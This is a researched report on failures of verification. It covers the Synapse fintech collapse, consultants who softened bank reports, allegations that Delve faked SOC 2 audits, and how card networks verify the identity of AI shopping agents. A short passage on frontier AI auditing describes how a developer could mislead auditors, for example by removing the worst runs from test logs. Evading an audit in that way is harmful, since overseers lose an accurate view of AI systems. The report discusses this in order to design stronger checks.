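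On 11 May Evolve lost access to the online dashboard it used to look up savers' balances, and Synapse stopped sending its daily ledger reports. Evolve froze all the accounts, and Lineage did the same. Savers could not use their cards or receive their wages. Some told the CFPB that they could not pay for rent, food or medical care. One Yotta user, David Schulzinger, had around $53,000 deposited when his wife faced a health emergency, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Payments to Synapse Victims Clouded by Questions Over Fund* (2025).

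The court appointed Jelena McWilliams as trustee on 24 May. Synapse had run out of money and dismissed its last employees the same day, so it had nobody left to explain the ledger. A forensic accounting firm quoted more than she could pay. She agreed that the banks should reconcile their records with one another, and she referred their questions to Synapse's former chief executive.

On 6 June the banks told Synapse's bankruptcy trustee, McWilliams, that they held about $180 million, while the records showed that savers were owed about $265 million, a gap of about $85 million. Later that month she estimated the gap at $65 million to $96 million, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*. A year later the range was still $65 million to $95 million, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*.

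### Four banks with four explanations

AMG trusted the apps' own records. Nearly all of its apps had confirmed their users' balances, so AMG thought it could pay everyone on its list within two weeks.

Evolve said it could reconcile the accounts it held through Synapse itself, but not those of Synapse Brokerage, for which it had only processed payments. It argued that the savers with those accounts were the brokerage's customers, and that the trustee or the court should decide what each was owed. Lineage said it had never made agreements with savers, and that most of the money it held should go to institutions that had dealt with the brokerage directly. American Bank held only $43,339.67 for savers and said the other banks owed it about $2.3 million for card payments.

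Each bank may have described its role accurately, but together these positions left the job of working out what Ana was owed to Synapse, not to any of the banks.

The banks also had doubts about the ledger. They asked why it assigned accounts with negative balances to some banks and not to others, and whether Synapse had changed how it allocated money among the banks between 8 May and 17 May, the last day of usable records.

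The $85 million was missing from the four banks' combined total, so money sitting in the wrong bank cannot explain the gap. If $300 that should be at Lineage is still at AMG, Lineage has too little and AMG too much, but the total is right. Either money had left the banks without the ledger showing it, or the ledger credited savers with money that had never arrived. A full comparison of the ledger with payment records might have shown which, but the trustee could not afford one.

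### The order against Evolve

On 14 June 2024 the Federal Reserve (2024) announced an enforcement action against Evolve, taken jointly with the Arkansas State Bank Department. Examinations in 2023 had found that Evolve engaged in unsafe and unsound practices because it had no effective system for managing the risks of its fintech partnerships. Its controls were also too weak to comply with AML and consumer protection laws.

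The Federal Reserve's *Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* states that examiners reported on Evolve's risk management and consumer compliance in August 2023. In January 2024 they reported weaknesses in sanctions compliance and further deficiencies in AML compliance that violated the rule requiring banks to have an adequate AML programme.

The order required Evolve to collect and keep complete information on who its customers were, where their wealth came from and what transactions to expect from them. It had to set a timetable for fixing deficient checks on existing customers of its fintech division. An outside reviewer had to check wire transfers linked to Evolve's partners from April to September 2023 for any suspicious activity Evolve had missed. Evolve could not take on new fintech partners without its supervisors' approval.

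One clause required Evolve to make sure that it and its partners clearly defined and maintained their responsibilities for the main ledger and for the records of individual customers' balances, including during a serious disruption. This was sensible, but by the CFPB's account, Synapse was responsible for tracking the money and failed to do so, which suggests that unclear duties were not the main problem.

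The order imposed no fine. An Evolve spokesperson told Banking Dive that it was "similar to orders received by others in the industry" and did not affect existing customers. The Federal Reserve described its action as independent of the Synapse bankruptcy, which fits the dates, since examiners had already criticised Evolve's oversight of its partners about nine months before the freeze. But US bank examination reports are confidential, so the apps and their savers could not act on the warning.

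### Failed ledgers and failed customer checks

A customer check confirms who a saver is, and a ledger records what she is owed. Evolve had problems with its customer checks, but most of the known harm to savers came from problems with the ledger. Perfect checks would have left the same shortfall. Neither the trustee's reports nor the CFPB's complaint links the missing money to a false identity.

Poor customer checks mostly hurt other people, such as the victims of a fraudster who moves money through a badly checked account. That harm is harder to count, and the order against Evolve does not estimate it. The two failures overlapped a little. By March 2025, the payments still outstanding were mostly returned payments and very small balances belonging to people without a valid address on file. Evolve's weak oversight of its partners could also have let both failures continue.

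Similarly, a merchant can know exactly who runs an AI agent and still be unable to establish what the user had authorised when a purchase is disputed. If the merchant keeps only the verifier's approval, it depends on the verifier to produce the evidence later, and the verifier may have closed by then.

Keeping a copy of the records is not always enough either. Evolve received Synapse's ledger reports every day until May 2024, but told the trustee that the system was hard to interpret without people who knew it. Lineage hired a former Synapse employee to help reconcile its accounts. A merchant should therefore test whether its own staff can reconstruct a purchase from the records it holds, without the verifier's help.

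### What savers recovered

AMG began paying savers in May 2024, and Evolve and Lineage followed in June. Some people waited more than eight months. By April 2025 the banks had paid out the vast majority of the $219 million frozen in May 2024, according to *Chapter 11 Trustee’s Sixteenth Status Report* (McWilliams, 2025). The banks had first reported that $180 million was frozen. Many savers still had not received all their money. The trustee had stopped trying to reconcile the accounts because there was no money to pay for the work. She had given the banks copies of the ledger and some other files, but nobody would take custody of the rest of Synapse's data.

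In November 2025 a judge dismissed the bankruptcy case because Synapse could not repay its creditors and had found no viable buyer. Banking Dive reports that savers posting on a Yotta forum that week said they were still owed up to $63,000 each.

By then the CFPB had found another source of money for savers. It had sued Synapse in August 2025 for failing to keep adequate records, and in September the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (2025) imposed a $1 penalty. Synapse's trustee neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The penalty allowed the CFPB to compensate savers from its Civil Penalty Fund, which holds fines that other companies have paid.

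On 28 November the CFPB set aside $46 million for Synapse victims, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Victims to Get $46 Million Repayment From CFPB*. If the shortfall was between $60 million and $90 million, as the CFPB's complaint states, this would cover about half to three quarters of it. Fintech Business Weekly notes that $46 million is also the difference between the $265 million owed and the $219 million held, but says this may be a coincidence. American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims* reports that the announcement was a single line. It did not explain how the CFPB would divide the money.

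Yotta sued Evolve for fraud and negligence, accusing it of mismanaging deposits and running something like a Ponzi scheme. Evolve denies wrongdoing. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding who was right, because Synapse, an indispensable party, was defunct, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Yotta’s Fraud Suit Against Evolve Bank Dismissed by San Francisco Judge, Provisionally*. Yotta may still be able to sue in state court.

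Regulators have also taken action against Lineage. In June 2026 the bank accepted an order from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026) lists its requirements, which concern matters such as earnings, problem loans and capital rather than the missing money. Lineage neither admitted nor denied unsafe practices. PYMNTS's *Ex-Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Rebrands as Harpeth in Community Banking Pivot* (2026) reports that the bank has since renamed itself Harpeth Bank & Trust and turned to community banking.

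### Did the banks' legal responsibility help?

One could reply that someone was always accountable, because the banks were legally responsible throughout. Hiring Synapse did not release Evolve from its duties to its regulators, and a bank that holds savers' money has to return it.

The banks' legal responsibility helped the savers to some extent, and it worked quickly where the records were clear. The banks were solvent and supervised, and they were still operating after Synapse had dismissed its staff. They paid out most of the money they held. By late June 2024 they had paid most of the savers with individual deposit accounts, while discrepancies in Synapse's records delayed payments from the pooled accounts.

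It did much less about the shortfall. To recover the rest of her money, Ana would have to show which bank had held it and how much was there, and her balance in the app proves neither. Deposit insurance did not cover her loss because it pays when a bank fails, and none of the banks had failed. The Federal Reserve ordered Evolve to manage its partners better, but the order did not decide whether Evolve owed Ana anything.

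A law could instead make a bank that accepts pooled deposits pay savers whatever the middleman's ledger shows they are owed, unless the bank can prove from its own records that the money never arrived or has already gone back to the saver. Some banks would stop serving small apps and others would charge them more, so savers would lose some choice. But a bank would have a strong reason to check the ledger against its own cash every day and to stop taking deposits when the two didn't match. Evolve and Synapse knew about a gap of tens of millions of dollars for at least eight months before the accounts froze, and savers had no way of knowing.

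## Verifiers paid by the firms they check: bank consultants and Delve

Synapse worked for the banks that depended on its records, but consultants and auditors often work for the firm they are checking, and the people who depend on their findings neither choose nor pay them. Between 2013 and 2015, New York's bank regulator reached settlements with Deloitte, PwC and Promontory over reports they had changed to suit the banks that hired them. In March 2026 an anonymous customer made a more sweeping accusation against Delve, an American start-up that helps companies pass security audits. No regulator or court appears to have ruled on it by early December 2026.

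### Three reports for New York's regulator

A regulator that finds problems at a bank can require the bank to hire an outside consultant, then use the consultant's report to decide what to do next. This lets a small agency examine years of payments using the consultant's staff. The bank usually chooses and pays the consultant.

In 2004 the British bank Standard Chartered agreed with New York's banking department and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to have an independent firm review AML controls at its New York branch. The bank hired Deloitte's financial advisory arm. A draft of Deloitte's report included a recommendation that discussed how banks could manipulate payment messages in "cover payments" to evade AML controls. In these dollar transfers, the American bank in the middle could move the money without seeing the customers' names. Deloitte removed the recommendation from the final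 report, mainly because Standard Chartered objected, according to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*.

Standard Chartered was itself using cover payments in this way. In 2012 it settled charges that its New York branch had cleared about $250 billion for Iranian customers between 2001 and 2007, partly by using such payments to hide who the customers were (Zagaris 2016). The regulator found no evidence that Deloitte knew of any violation or helped to conceal one. But if the recommendation had stayed in, the regulator would have had a reason to ask about cover payments years earlier. Deloitte had also emailed Standard Chartered two confidential reports about AML problems at other banks it advised. In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to take no consulting work for a year at banks the department regulates.

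Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ hired PwC in June 2007 to spend a year searching its past wire transfers for payments that involved countries under US sanctions. In the eleventh month, PwC learned that the bank had instructed staff to delete details that would have triggered sanctions alerts. A few weeks earlier, the bank had told regulators it had no such policy. The deletions cast doubt on the whole review, because PwC was searching data supplied by the bank, and a search for "Sudan" would miss any payment from which staff had already deleted the word.

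In its draft report for regulators, PwC wrote that if it had known about the instructions from the start, "we would have used a different approach in completing this project". At the bank's request, PwC replaced this warning with a statement that the instructions "would not have impacted the completeness of the data available". Corporate Crime Reporter's *PriceWaterhouseCoopers Unit Fined for Improperly Altering a Report* lists other deletions that the bank requested. PwC removed its English translation of the instructions, which referred to "enemy countries" of the United States, and most of its discussion of them. It also removed a section that contradicted its new statement, about stray characters in the messages, such as "SUD#AN", that had stopped PwC's own filter from catching some transactions.

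In August 2014 PwC agreed to pay $25 million and to stay out of such consulting for two years. According to the Washington Examiner's *PriceWaterhouseCoopers to pay $25M in bank case*, the head of PwC's US advisory business said the settlement concerned a single engagement completed more than six years earlier. The Bank of England's *PRA imposes fines on The Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ Limited* (2017) reports that New York fined the bank $315 million in November 2014 for pressing PwC to water down the report. British regulators then fined the bank and a sister company nearly £27 million for not being open with them about the New York case.

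The Promontory case is harder to judge. Standard Chartered's lawyers hired the firm in April 2010 to review old payments for sanctions problems, and New York's regulator used its work when deciding on the 2012 settlement. Promontory first wrote that some transactions "should be called to the attention of the authorities". It changed this to "may be of interest to the authorities" after a lawyer for the bank suggested that a milder phrase would be "slightly less alarming". At the lawyers' request, it also renamed a category of "potential violations" as payments with a US link "for which no exemption or potential violation has been identified". Other changes came from inside the firm, where a senior analyst asked colleagues to replace a table's title, "missed terms", with something "sterile", according to Courthouse News' *NY Slams Consultant Over Chartered Scandal*.

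Promontory replied that the regulator had taken a handful of emails out of context. It said it had reviewed about 131,000 transactions worth more than $590 billion, and that a two-year investigation had identified "no substantive errors". Export Law Blog went further, arguing that New York had punished Promontory for analysing whether the payments were illegal instead of assuming that they were. This is a fair point about some of the edits, because whether a payment broke sanctions law is a legal question, and a consultant who labels everything a potential violation can also mislead a regulator. The argument is a weaker answer to the regulator's finding that Promontory left out timelines that would have shown violations increasing.

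Under its August 2015 settlement with the New York State Department of Financial Services, Promontory paid $15 million and, for six months, accepted no new work that required the department's confidential information (*In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, 2015). It conceded only that "in certain instances" it had not met the department's current requirements, and it did not admit that it lacked independence.

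| Consultant and year of settlement | Bank | What changed in the report | Who wanted the change | Payment | Suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, 2013 | Standard Chartered | A recommendation on cover payments disappeared | Mainly the bank | $10 million | 1 year |
| PwC, 2014 | Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi UFJ | A warning about the data became a reassurance | The bank | $25 million | 2 years |
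| Promontory, 2015 | Standard Chartered | Wording became milder and timelines disappeared | The bank's lawyers and Promontory's own staff | $15 million | 6 months, new work only |

The Solo Group vouched for clients whose trades made it money. These consultants' only known stake was in pleasing the banks that paid them, not in the payments they reviewed.

### What a SOC 2 report is

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, the measures it uses to protect its systems and its customers' data. A hospital buying scheduling software usually asks for the seller's SOC 2 report instead of sending its own experts to inspect the seller's security. The seller hires a firm of certified public accountants, which must be independent of it and follow the standards of their professional body, the American Institute of CPAs. The seller can then show the same report to every customer.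 The law doesn't generally require this form of certification, but large American businesses often won't buy software without it.

The company writes a description of its system and lists its controls, often with outside help. For each control, the auditor has to design a test, examine the evidence and record the result. The auditor then gives an overall opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months.

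If the company promised to delete a customer's data when the customer leaves, the auditor would pick some departed customers and look for proof of deletion. If nobody left during the period, the auditor would have nothing to test and should say so. An auditor therefore cannot properly write the result before learning these facts about the particular company.

An operator of AI agents can also show a merchant a SOC 2 report. The report may be useful evidence of how well the operator protects passwords and card details, but, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it does not cover the agent's behaviour.

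### The accusations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, raised $32 million in July 2025 and promised to use AI to get companies ready for audits in days rather than months. In December 2025 an anonymous email told hundreds of its customers that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their confidential draft reports had been publicly accessible. The email also alleged that Delve, not the auditors, was producing the reports. In March 2026 the post *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) laid out the case against the company in detail. Its author works for one of those customers and had compared notes with people at others.

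DeepDelver's main evidence is the leaked drafts, 494 of which were SOC 2 reports. An odd sentence listing "virtual servers, etc." as part of the company's infrastructure appeared in 493 of them. That proves little on its own, since companies often describe their systems using the same template. The more serious evidence is in the parts that only an auditor may write. Some drafts already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's overall opinion before the customer had supplied its description, network diagram or signature. Other drafts, apparently trial runs, gave the same favourable opinion with strings of random letters in place of the company's name.

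The results are hard to believe. All 259 Type II drafts stated that the auditor could not test the deletion of departing customers' data because no customer had left. If each company had a 95% chance of going three months without losing a customer, which is generous for a young software business, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be about one in 600,000. All 259 drafts also reported no security incidents and no significant changes among key staff. Every draft listed cybersecurity insurance as a control and said the auditor could not test it because there had been no incidents, although an auditor can check for insurance by asking for the policy.

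DeepDelver also examined 322 public "trust pages", on which Delve's customers displayed their security measures to buyers. All but one listed the same 51 measures. DeepDelver's own company could publish its page before it had done any work, and the page still claimed tests that the company never ran. Delve also supplied ready-made minutes for board meetings, and DeepDelver's company adopted minutes of a meeting that never took place. By this account, the customer made false statements too.

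DeepDelver says that more than 99% of Delve's recent customers went to one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient. Delve presented them as American, but DeepDelver's search of addresses and company records suggested that they operated from India. An auditor's location matters less than whether a properly licensed auditor did the tests. The best evidence on that question is a draft that has a third audit firm's cover but Accorp's licence number at the end of the opinion. DeepDelver also reports that a Gradient director offered to arrange a SOC 2 report and a certificate under ISO 27001, an international security standard, for less than $2,000 in total.

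Most of this evidence comes from drafts, and an auditor could have replaced the text before signing. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for a few companies and found that only the signature was new. That is too few to establish what happened in hundreds of audits, and DeepDelver is an anonymous, unhappy customer. However, anyone with the leaked files can repeat the counts.

### Delve's answer

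Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company conducts audits or issues reports. It says that Delve's software collects information, gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for customers to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. According to Delve, its drafts look alike because companies adopt standard sets of controls, using templates that come from the auditors. Delve also says that its sample minutes and policies are only starting points and that customers may choose their own auditor.

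Templates can explain why hundreds of companies list the same controls, and even why their auditors plan the same tests, but not why the test results were already filled in. If the auditors supplied the results too, as Delve's account of the templates might imply, they would be more to blame, but the reports would be no more reliable.

In a later, more apologetic statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, writes that the company grew quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He says Delve will remove audit firms that do not meet its standards, halt all automation that touches audit work, and offer every active customer a free new audit. He also alleges that the accuser was an attacker who bought Delve's service under false pretences and stole its internal data. That allegation, if true, tends to confirm that the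 spreadsheet is genuine, as does his calling it "our audit tracking spreadsheet".

If independent auditors examined a random sample of Delve's customers and mostly confirmed the original results, the accusation would look much weaker. The new audits Delve has offered won't cover a random sample, because customers have to ask for one, and those with the weakest controls have the least reason to do so. Delve has not published any results from the new audits.

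Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers, including the AI companies Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x, have said they are moving to Delve's rivals. Delve also lost its place at Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, in April 2026 (Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*). The customers and Y Combinator made business decisions, not findings of fraud, and may have thought the accusations were true or merely embarrassing.

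### LiteLLM and a certificate that stopped nothing

LiteLLM is widely used software that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in one format. It held SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications arranged through Delve. In March 2026 it suffered a supply-chain compromise, an attack in which someone plants malicious code in software that other companies install. This made it the obvious example for anyone arguing that fake compliance leads to real harm.

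There is no evidence that the certificates caused the compromise, and LiteLLM would have been just as exposed without them. At most, a thorough audit might have led the company to tighten control of its software releases. But auditors test only some controls, and companies with genuine reports also get hacked. Nor has anyone shown that LiteLLM's own audit was fake, which would take evidence about that audit, not just about Delve's other customers.

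The certificates may also have done harm by persuading some customers to install LiteLLM, but developers often install free software without asking for a security report. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* claims in its headline that Mercor, a recruitment company caught up in the LiteLLM attack, exposed 40,000 people by trusting a fraudulent compliance start-up. The headline presents alleged fraud as fact, and nobody has demonstrated the causal link it claims. The same page offers readers a discount at one of Delve's competitors, so its publisher also has a commercial interest.

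LiteLLM is now having its controls certified again. Its chief executive, Dholakia, announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would use Vanta, another compliance platform, and look for independent auditors. He did not mention Delve or the attack.

### Who pays and who reads

The payment conflict arises because the company being checked chooses the auditor. The company wants a clean report quickly and cheaply, and it can hire another auditor if one is difficult. Its customers want an accurate report but have no say in who writes it.

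DeepDelver's company spent about four hours, plus two hours per employee, getting certified with Delve. Doing the work properly afterwards took more than 200 hours. For a company with 20 employees, the quick route would take 44 hours instead of at least 200. If an hour of staff time costs $100, that saves at least $15,600, before counting any difference in fees. Delve also cut its price from $15,000 to $6,000 once DeepDelver's company mentioned a competitor, and the lower price included an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour security test. A buyer should have wondered how $6,000 could cover two certifications and 200 hours of skilled testing.

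The quick route helps a company only if its customers accept the result. According to DeepDelver, quite a few large companies ticked a box without looking at the report. Others asked for the evidence behind it, and DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it had none. Careful readers therefore impose some discipline. But reading closely takes time and effort, and it also protects the other customers, so each has a reason to leave it to someone else.

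A single Delve draft looks fairly ordinary, so even a careful reader would have struggled to spot the strongest evidence. The pattern appears when someone compares reports on different companies, much as sorting the Solo clients by owner would have exposed them. A large business that buys software from dozens of start-ups may have had several of these reports on file.

In the bank cases, by contrast, the regulator read the reports and cared a great deal about them. It was misled because the banks saw the drafts first and could ask for changes. The regulator saw only the final version, so closer reading would not have helped much when the important sentence was missing.

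### Reputation, licences and repeat business

Auditors argue that payment by the client isn't enough to corrupt an audit, since otherwise nobody would have paid for one. Their opinions are worth money only because people trust them, so a firm that sells one dishonest opinion puts the value of all its others at risk. Auditors can also lose their licences, and they need to stay on good terms with the regulators who will read their next report.

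Reputation matters to these firms. Before it settled, Promontory had offered about $20 million if it could avoid both an admission and a suspension, according to a press report that Zagaris cites, while the regulator wanted $15 million with both. Promontory was apparently willing to pay $5 million more to protect its name and its access to work. But a firm's reputation only suffers if somebody finds out what it did. New York's settlements came about eight years after Deloitte's work, six after PwC's and four after Promontory's, and the investigators needed internal emails and drafts that ordinary readers don't see. It probably also helped that New York was already investigating the banks.

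Delve's auditors had less of a reputation to protect. Most of their customers were Delve's customers, many of whom had never heard of the auditors, and the buyers who accepted the reports often didn't check who had signed them. Customers began to leave within weeks of the accusations becoming public, but most of the damage was to Delve's reputation.

Licensing was weak in both cases. New York did not license the consultants at all, but a state law lets it deny them access to confidential regulatory information. Almost no consulting at a regulated bank is possible without that information, so this indirect threat turned out to be strong. SOC 2 auditors do need licences, but the accountant Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, finds it unclear who checks their work when both the company and its customers are private. He points to the American audit firm BF Borgers, which a regulator did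 inspect. Inspectors found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 audits they examined, yet Oliver says the consequences were minimal for years. The Securities and Exchange Commission eventually charged the firm with fabricating audit documents behind more than 1,500 filings.

A consultant that wants more work from banks needs the goodwill of both the banks and the regulator. Promontory seems to have given the bank's goodwill more weight. The bank paid the firm $54.5 million for the review and another $12.4 million for other work between 2007 and 2014, and a senior analyst wrote that the most important thing was to "get to the end of the project without jeopardizing our relationship with" the bank. The $15 million settlement was about 28% of the fee for the review. At PwC, a director on the project put the client's satisfaction first in his emails, and the regulator found that nobody corrected him.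 He later became a partner. Banking and Finance Law Daily (2015) reports that PwC withheld more than 20% of his pay after the regulator's investigation exposed the emails.

We can't tell from these cases how often audits go wrong, because honest audits rarely make the news. To PwC's credit, its staff found the instructions and, following professional standards, wrote the warning into the draft, but the client had it taken out. That suggests a need to protect auditors' findings after they are written, as well as to make sure auditors look hard enough.

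### Keeping auditors independent

New York's 2013 settlement with Deloitte included a code for consultants that the regulator meant to apply to the whole industry. The consultant and the bank must disclose all the work the consultant did for the bank in the previous three years. The final report must name everyone at the bank who commented substantively on drafts. The consultant and the bank must keep records of any recommendations the bank did not adopt and give those records to the regulator. The consultant must report material disagreements, and the regulator meets the consultant at least monthly, without the bank if necessary.

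Under this code, Deloitte's missing recommendation would probably have reached the regulator as one the bank had rejected. PwC might still have given in, but it would have had to report the disagreement, which it could have done at a monthly meeting, or break the code. Promontory's settlement added a duty to document every change suggested by a client or its lawyers. That duty would have covered the "slightly less alarming" edit but not the changes that Promontory's staff made unprompted because they already knew what the client would like. Requiring consultants to send the regulator every draft would cover both.

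Disclosure rules also encourage people to put less in writing. Vedder Price, a law firm that had referred clients to Promontory, advised banks and consultants in *Understanding the Promontory Agreement* not to discuss regulatory strategy by email, and reminded them that telephone calls and meetings "still have their places". This is ordinary legal caution, but it leaves regulators with fewer written records to examine.

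None of this would have helped much against the conduct alleged at Delve. A log of changes is useless if nothing changes between the first draft and the last, and SOC 2 reports don't go to a regulator who could inspect the log. Repeat audits would be more effective. A professional body could pick a few reports from each audit firm every year and have another firm redo the tests. If all of a firm's reports are copies, redoing the tests for one is enough to expose the copying. Repeat audits would probably have missed Promontory's milder wording, since the underlying numbers seem to have been right.

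Another remedy is for a regulator, rather than the company, to choose the auditor from an approved list and pay it from a levy on the industry. This would remove the auditor's incentive to please the company, which was the motive in all three bank cases. It could also have kept Delve from steering customers to particular firms. But whoever chooses the auditors has interests too. Promontory's lawyer complained that the New York regulator's former head had left to start his own consulting firm, which might gain from action against a competitor. Under the American Bar Association's 2015 standards, monitors, the outsiders who oversee a company after a settlement, should be independent of the government as well as the company.

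*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, based on deep access to non-public information and graded on four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. Readers could tell from a stated level how hard the auditor looked, which buyers cannot easily tell from a SOC 2 badge.

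PwC's review shows why the difference matters. It was a time-limited search of data the bank supplied, and it nearly ended before anyone learned that the bank had been altering the data. An auditor who allowed for deception from the start would have compared the bank's messages with the copies held by other banks. Developers could mislead an auditor similarly, for example by removing the worst runs from test logs, so an audit at a high level should include a way to check that the logs are complete.

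Assurance levels would help less against an auditor who skips the testing. If the accusations about Delve are right, the people who signed its customers' reports claimed to have tested controls they never looked at, and they could just as easily have claimed a high assurance level. Someone would have to check the auditors' work. Even a demanding audit could end like PwC's, with a client objecting to a truthful draft, so the developer's regulator or customers would need a right to see any changes made to the draft.

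## Agent identity schemes: card networks, signed web traffic and registries

An audit report describes how a company worked over some past period, but a merchant that gets a request from an AI agent also has to know, within moments, whether the request really comes from that company. Several schemes now solve this with digital signatures, which are extremely hard to forge. The schemes also use directories that list whose signatures to accept, and deciding who belongs in them is harder than confirming who sent a request.

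### Visa's protocol, step by step

On 14 October, Visa (2025) unveiled its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. According to Visa, a start-up that wants merchants such as the small theatre to admit its shopping agent builds its service in a test environment, validates it in a certification environment and then goes live, with Visa's approval needed at each stage. The start-up must join Visa's service for replacing card numbers with tokens (stand-in numbers). It must also register with the Visa Agent Registry Service, so that Visa can check the agent's signature when the agent requests a payment credential.

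The start-up can instead join through an "Agent Enabler", a company that connects many agent operators to Visa and handles their onboarding. The enabler must send Visa the operator's legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It must also send either a business or tax number, or the details of the firm that processes the operator's card payments. A street address and a named contact person are optional, and the published list of fields does not include the operator's owners. A bank that knew only this much about a customer would fall well short of customer due diligence, though Visa has other compliance requirements and may learn more from those.

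Mastercard's guide for merchants, *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, explains that, for both networks, the operator then creates a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and registers the public key in the network's directory. A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.

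When the agent visits the theatre's website, it attaches a signature to its request. The signature covers the site's address, the page, the times when the signature was made and will expire, the key's identifier, a random value that the agent uses only once, and a label for browsing or paying. The theatre can check all this itself or leave it to Cloudflare, whose checks Lohe and Allen list in this order:

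1. Confirm that the request carries a signature.
2. Read the key's identifier and get the public key, from Cloudflare's own stored copy if it has one and otherwise from the network's directory.
3. Confirm that the signature is currently valid.
4. Confirm that nobody has recently used the same random value.
5. Confirm that the label is one the protocol allows.
6. Rebuild the text that the agent should have signed.
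7. Use the public key to check the signature against that text.

The fourth check stops an attacker from copying a genuine request and sending it again, but only if the theatre stores the random values for long enough. If it deletes them after eight minutes but accepts signatures that last an hour, a copied request will work for the remaining 52 minutes. Mastercard therefore tells merchants to store the values for eight minutes and refuse any signature that lasts longer. But the sample request in the same guide and its example from ChatGPT both have signatures that last an hour, so a merchant that followed the checklist would reject them.

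If an operator misbehaves, Visa can withdraw its approval and remove its key from the directory. This may not take effect everywhere at once, because a firm that has stored a copy of the key may keep accepting it until it checks the directory again. Visa's own signature check at the payment stage should limit the damage, since an agent that has lost its approval could still browse the theatre's site but not get a new payment credential.

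Visa (2026) also requires operators to get new approval before they modify any part of their software that interacts with a Visa product. This partly addresses the risk that an operator could replace an agent's model under the same credential. But it is debatable whether a new model counts as such a modification, and Visa would have to find out about the change to enforce the rule.

### Other ways to vouch for an agent

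Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same kind of signature. Mastercard registers and verifies each agent before it can make payments on the network, according to *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025). Its certification covers more than the operator's identity. Mastercard tells merchants that the networks check whether an agent confirms who the consumer is, gets explicit authorisation, avoids raw card numbers, records exactly what the consumer asked for, and follows privacy rules. Removing an agent's key from the directory makes a merchant's next lookup fail. Tokens limited to one merchant, one amount or a short period also reduce what a bad agent could spend before anyone noticed.

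An operator can also sign its web traffic without joining a card network. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT's agent using Web Bot Auth, an open proposal for signing automated requests that both card networks also built on. OpenAI publishes the public key on its own website, and the request includes the key's address. The operator therefore vouches for itself. A valid signature ties the request to chatgpt.com, which is useful to a merchant that already trusts OpenAI, but any operator could do the same with a newly bought domain. OpenAI can cancel the credential by taking down the key.

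Mastercard's sample code for merchants shows how easily the two kinds of directory could be confused. The code takes the directory's address from the request itself and has no visible step that checks it against a list of approved directories. Unless the library function that fetches the key does this, a fraudster could publish a directory, label a request as a card-network payment and pass verification. The guide does tell merchants who verify through a provider such as Cloudflare to make sure their trusted sources include the networks' directories. The sample also accepts only Visa's labels for browsing and paying, so it would reject agents certified by Mastercard.

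The Agent Name Service (ANS), for which the domain seller GoDaddy runs a registry, ties an agent to a web domain. The operator proves that it controls the domain, for example by adding a code from the registry to the domain's public settings. The registry then issues a certificate, a signed statement that links the agent's name and version number to a public key, and records this in a public log. So the registry vouches that whoever controls the domain registered this version of the agent. The registry can revoke the certificate, and the log shows the revocation.

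KYA-OS is an open specification that began as an identity extension for the Model Context Protocol, a common way for agents to use outside tools. It deals mainly with permission. The person or company behind the agent issues a signed credential that names the agent, lists what it may do and sets an expiry date. The issuer can withdraw the credential early by marking it on a published status list, which the service receiving the request should check. Because the issuer is vouching for its own agent, the credential means little unless the service also has good evidence of who the issuer is.

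The verifiable legal entity identifier (vLEI) identifies organisations and those who act for them. It is the digital form of a 20-character code that companies already use in financial transactions. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which the Financial Stability Board set up, approves the issuers. An issuer vouches that a company exists and has a valid code, and the company can then vouch for its representatives. A company could give an AI agent a credential in the same way. Whoever issued a credential can revoke it, and anyone who checks it later can see that it was revoked. Of these schemes, the vLEI probably gives the theatre the best evidence of which company it is dealing with, but it gives no evidence about the quality of the company's agent.

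### What a valid signature proves

If the theatre's checks succeed, it knows that someone with the private key recently signed a request for this page on this site. An attacker who steals the key can produce equally valid signatures until the network removes the key. In the networks' examples, the signature covers the page's address but not the contents of the order, so it doesn't prove how many seats the agent chose. The networks have separate signed objects for the consumer's identity.

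Some of Visa's descriptions claim more than the signature can prove. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says that checking the signature ensures that the request is authentic, unaltered and from a trustworthy source. The mathematics supports the claims that the request is authentic and that the parts the agent signed are unaltered. Whether the source is trustworthy depends on how well Visa checked the operator. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the introduction to its sample code, adds that a merchant can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". But the agent signs with the operator's key, not the user's, so the theatre is taking the operator's word that the user agreed.

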